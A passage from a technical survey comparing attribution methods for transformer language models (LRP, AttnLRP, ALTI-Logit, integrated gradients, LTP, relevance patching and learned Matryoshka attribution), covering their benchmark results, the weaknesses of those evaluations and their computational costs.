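
Ferrando and colleagues had built a similar test for ALTI-Logit, but they labeled the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT2-small was about 0.60 with those labels and is 0.81 with the corrected ones. This difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on that model, so the labels matter as much as the method. The corrected labels are not perfect either, because the parser sometimes makes mistakes.

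Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of the comparison because it requires choosing a baseline and a number of steps, and a user who has no correct answers to check against can't tune them. It also takes many more passes through the network. These are good reasons to prefer another method in practice, but they don't show how accurate integrated gradients is. Without it, the only direct methods in the comparison are gradient × input, which fails for known reasons, and ALTI-Logit, which is only partly direct. The results therefore can't show whether direct or layer-by-layer decomposition is better in general.

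Several members of the team also helped develop LRP and AttnLRP. This makes the GPT-2 results more credible, because a competing method performed best there.

### Each method wins in its own paper

Developers ran most of the earlier perturbation tests on their own methods. Ali and colleagues tested their rules for attention and normalisation on seven text datasets and two graph datasets. In one test, they started with a text made entirely of "UNK" placeholders and restored the original tokens in order of relevance. They measured the average probability of the correct class along the way, so higher is better. In the other, they replaced tokens with placeholders, starting with those whose relevance was closest to zero, and measured the squared change in the logits, so lower is better.

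| Method | IMDB, restoring | SST-2, restoring | IMDB, removing | SST-2, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 1.04 | 2.43 |
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |

IMDB and SST-2 are both sets of film reviews. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. LRP came first on all nine datasets in both tests. Gradient × input did far better here than on verb agreement, particularly when restoring tokens. But the tasks differ a great deal, because a review usually contains several words that reveal its sentiment, so a method can find useful tokens without finding one particular word.

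Achtibat and colleagues later found AttnLRP more faithful than this version of LRP. Ferrando and colleagues had already found that ALTI-Logit did better than gradient methods and attention rollout. Each of these methods did best in the paper that introduced it, where its developers chose the datasets, competing methods and settings. Such results show that a method can work well, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with the others.

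The same caution applies to a newer method. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from the vector of output weights for the target token and pass it backwards through the network. On the way, they replace each nonlinear step with a linear approximation. If $t_i$ is the vector that arrives at input position $i$, the relevance of the token with embedding $x_i$ is

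$$R_i=x_i^\top t_i.$$

This method (LTP) is gradient × input with a modified gradient, like the fast implementation of LRP. For every attention head, it splits the result among the value, key and query paths with weights that add up to 1. Weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ would give the same split as AttnLRP, whose softmax rule LTP also uses. LTP is therefore close to AttnLRP with adjustable weights and, like AttnLRP, it does not conserve relevance at the softmax.

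Jantsch and colleagues tested relevance scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three tasks: completing facts (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and classifying film reviews (IMDb). They measured the probability of the correct next token after setting the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, and again after keeping only those tokens. Their overall measure is the second probability minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens.

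| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

DePass is a decomposition method that carries contributions forward through the network. Integrated gradients does much better than gradient × input on all three tasks, which partly fills the gap that Arras and colleagues left. Gradient × input is again close to chance on two of the tasks.

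Ali and colleagues found attention-based scores clearly inferior, but on SQuAD the attention weights do almost as well as LTP. This is probably because answering a question about a passage often means copying a phrase from it, and attention weights show where the model copies from. The table has no entry for LRP or AttnLRP. A comparison with AttnLRP would be the most useful addition, since LTP resembles it so closely.

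### Explaining errors on realistic benchmarks

Verb agreement is an easy task that models rarely fail. Tan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to failures by Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), long tasks with tools (GAIA2), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus). The target was the contrast described earlier, between the first wrong token and a better alternative.

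On 60 of these cases, they compared AttnLRP with two other methods by masking the highest-ranked tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Cases in which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Both versions of LRP find influential tokens faster than the gradient does. They hardly differ from each other, and the gap between them is much smaller than on Llama in the verb test. The experiment shows only that the model no longer preferred the original error after masking, not that masking corrected the answer. Masking an instruction could change the model's choice simply because it damages the prompt.

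Tan and colleagues also measured how concentrated the scores were. The ten highest-ranked tokens received about 52% of the total with AttnLRP, 51% with the other version of LRP, and 44% with the gradient. Concentrated scores are easier to read, but a method can concentrate them on the wrong tokens.

Whether the scores hold up in tests is separate from what the heatmaps explain. In one example, the prompt was to write a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the word "commas" in the prompt had clearly negative relevance, meaning it counted against writing a comma. For the smallest model, the word's relevance was not clearly negative. Tan and colleagues interpreted this as the model giving the instruction too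 little weight, a pattern they found more often than any other.

Reading these heatmaps requires judgement. Annotators could see an explanation in the heatmap for 34 of 57 cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus. But before discussing their criteria, two annotators classified cases the same way only 47% to 71% of the time, depending on the benchmark. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of the programming cases. A user reading a single heatmap alone will probably make mistakes.

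Larger models gave the wrong tokens less support, and the total relevance for those tokens was more negative. Part of this drop in relevance is expected, because AttnLRP scores add up roughly to the logit difference (apart from what the softmax and biases absorb), so their sum tends to fall when the difference falls. The change in how relevance is distributed is more informative. The instruction counted against the wrong token overall in the larger models, but not in the smallest one.

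### Attribution graphs for reasoning

If the heatmap gave no explanation, Tan and colleagues built an *attribution graph*, which records how relevance flows between token positions in successive layers. In one example, the model had repeated a request word for word, as instructed. It should then have written double angle brackets to start its answer, but it wrote "First", the opening word of the next sentence in the prompt. The heatmap showed strong relevance for both options. The graph showed that at layer 16 the relevance of the brackets rose from 6.7 to 14.0 in absolute size, putting them ahead of "First", but that "First" gained more in the layers above.

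Mathematical errors were harder to explain. After correctly writing that $1.0175^{20}\approx 1.4$, one model continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. The graph adds up the relevance of all neurons at a token position, so it cannot show a calculation that different neurons carry out at the same position. This left many of the MATH cases unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing single neurons, which AttnLRP allows, but leave this for later work.

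They also found that relevance usually shifted most near the end of the network, and they recommend focusing on the last six to eight layers when trying to correct errors. They base this advice only on the graphs. Testing it would require changing those layers and checking whether the errors disappear.

### Scores for parts inside the network

LRP assigns relevance to every neuron on its way back to the input, so the same pass also provides scores for attention heads and whole layers. A head's score is the sum of the relevances of the numbers in its output. Gradient × input can also score these internal parts, by multiplying hidden activations by their gradients. Most direct methods don't define scores for internal parts. REAT gives only one score per word, and a Taylor decomposition of the whole function contains only input terms. ALTI-Logit gives scores for heads and layers, but not for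 single neurons.

Researchers can test the scores of internal components by intervening on those components, which is harder to do convincingly with input tokens. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two similar prompts with different correct answers. They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the second, and measure how the logit changes. The replacement comes from a real text, so it is less artificial than a zero or a placeholder, although the mix of activations from two runs may still be unusual.

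Each component needs its own forward pass. GPT2-small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so patching every neuron would take 36,864 passes for one pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* approximates all the effects at once. If a component has activation $h_b$ on the first prompt and $h_s$ on the second, the estimate is

$$(h_b-h_s)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h},$$

where $\ell$ is the logit difference and the gradient comes from the first prompt. This is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline.

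*Relevance patching*, or RelP, keeps the difference in activation but replaces the ordinary gradient with one modified using LRP rules. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) group it with AttnLRP as a method of this kind in *Matryoshka Attribution*.

A single tanh shows when the modification helps. Suppose a component has an activation of 2 on the first prompt and affects the logit only through tanh. As in the earlier comparison, LRP uses a slope of 0.48, while the ordinary derivative is 0.07.

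| Activation on the second prompt | True effect of patching | Attribution patching | With the LRP slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| −2 | 1.93 | 0.28 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

The ordinary gradient is too small in every row because the curve is nearly flat at 2. The LRP slope is exact in the first two rows but gives more than twice the true effect in the last, because it is measured from zero to the current activation rather than between the two prompts' activations. DeepLIFT's slope, which uses both runs, would be exact in all three. Relevance patching should therefore help most when the second prompt changes an activation a lot, but it can overestimate the effect of small changes on the flat part of a curve.

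Tests on real models fit the view that nonlinear parts make the scores less reliable. Arora and colleagues compared how methods rank the components of language models. The weaker gradient-based methods gave rankings similar to those of the stronger methods for attention heads but not for MLP blocks. AttnLRP's rankings resembled those from direct interventions.

### Learning which components matter

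Arora and colleagues propose to learn the ranking instead of deriving it from propagation rules. Every component $H$ gets a score $s_H$, initially zero. Each training step draws a random budget $k$ and computes

$$\alpha_H=\sigma(s_H+c_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the constant $c_k$ makes the values $\alpha_H$ add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1.5, for example, $c_k$ is zero and the values are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. The model then runs with a mixture of activations at each component. A fraction $\alpha_H$ comes from the component's own computation and the rest from the second prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps the correct answer for the first prompt. Because the budget varies, components that matter even when the budget is small rise to the top.

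Arora and colleagues prove that, with ordinary gradient descent, the method's expected scores after the first step are approximately weighted integrated-gradients scores minus the average of those scores over all components. The weight at a fraction $t$ of the path between the prompts is $6t(1-t)$, so the middle of the path counts most. Later steps move away from this result if doing so preserves the answer better.

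The learned scores were evaluated on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers twelve combinations of tasks and models, from GPT2-small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components unchanged and replaces the activations of all the others with those from the second prompt. It then rescales the resulting logit difference linearly, so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component replaced scores 0. The final score is the area under the curve of this value as the share of unchanged components grows to 100%.

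Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 for ranking connections between components on the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, and the runner-up scored 1.95. In tests on the public data, Arora and colleagues found that it significantly outperformed all the baselines they had tuned, including AttnLRP and integrated gradients.

A selection of components that reproduced the model well at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 does not indicate good reproduction. Scores rise above 1 when the ranking leaves out components that oppose the correct answer, which makes the logit difference larger than in the full model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and that half of the area comes from selections with more than 50% of the components, so small selections hardly affect the score.

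They therefore add a measure called compactness, which records how often the model still prefers the correct answer and gives small selections more weight. On this measure the lead largely disappears, and Matryoshka attribution is either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind it, depending on the type of component. A direct method can thus also do well inside a network if it records the gradients of the hidden activations at every step along the path, though the resulting scores no longer have to add up to the difference in output.

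Learned scores rank components across a whole dataset of prompt pairs, whereas relevance divides one logit into shares. Adding the same constant to every learned score does not change the ranking. Because learned scores do not divide up a logit, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended methods that optimise the user's task directly.

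### Passes and memory

LRP and its variants cost little more than an ordinary gradient. The following counts are for one input and one target, with integrated gradients at $m$ steps:

| Method | Passes through the network | Internal scores in the same run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Every neuron |
| LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Every neuron |
| LTP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Heads and neurons |
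| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward | Heads and layers |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | Only with extra recording |
| Activation patching | 1 forward per component | The patched component |

With 100 steps, integrated gradients needs 100 times as many passes as LRP. DecompX needs only one forward pass, but the vectors it stores take up much more memory. Learned attribution needs thousands of training steps, though only once per task. Earlier mask-learning methods have to train a new mask for each size of selection, and Arora and colleagues estimate that doing this properly takes about 50 times as much computation as their method.

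LRP's single backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden state, but not how much of it came from each state in the layer above. An attribution graph needs those connections, and finding them takes a separate backward pass for each target position. Tan and colleagues reduce the time by processing several targets together. For a text of 1,508 tokens and a model with 0.6 billion parameters, processing one target at a time took 6.2 seconds and 89 megabytes of memory, a figure that evidently excludes the model's weights, which take up more. Eight at a time took 2.7 seconds and 649 megabytes. With sixteen, memory use doubled and the time rose to 3.5 seconds. The same text took 13.3 seconds and 2.2 gigabytes on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the GAIA2 prompts are on average about eight times as long.
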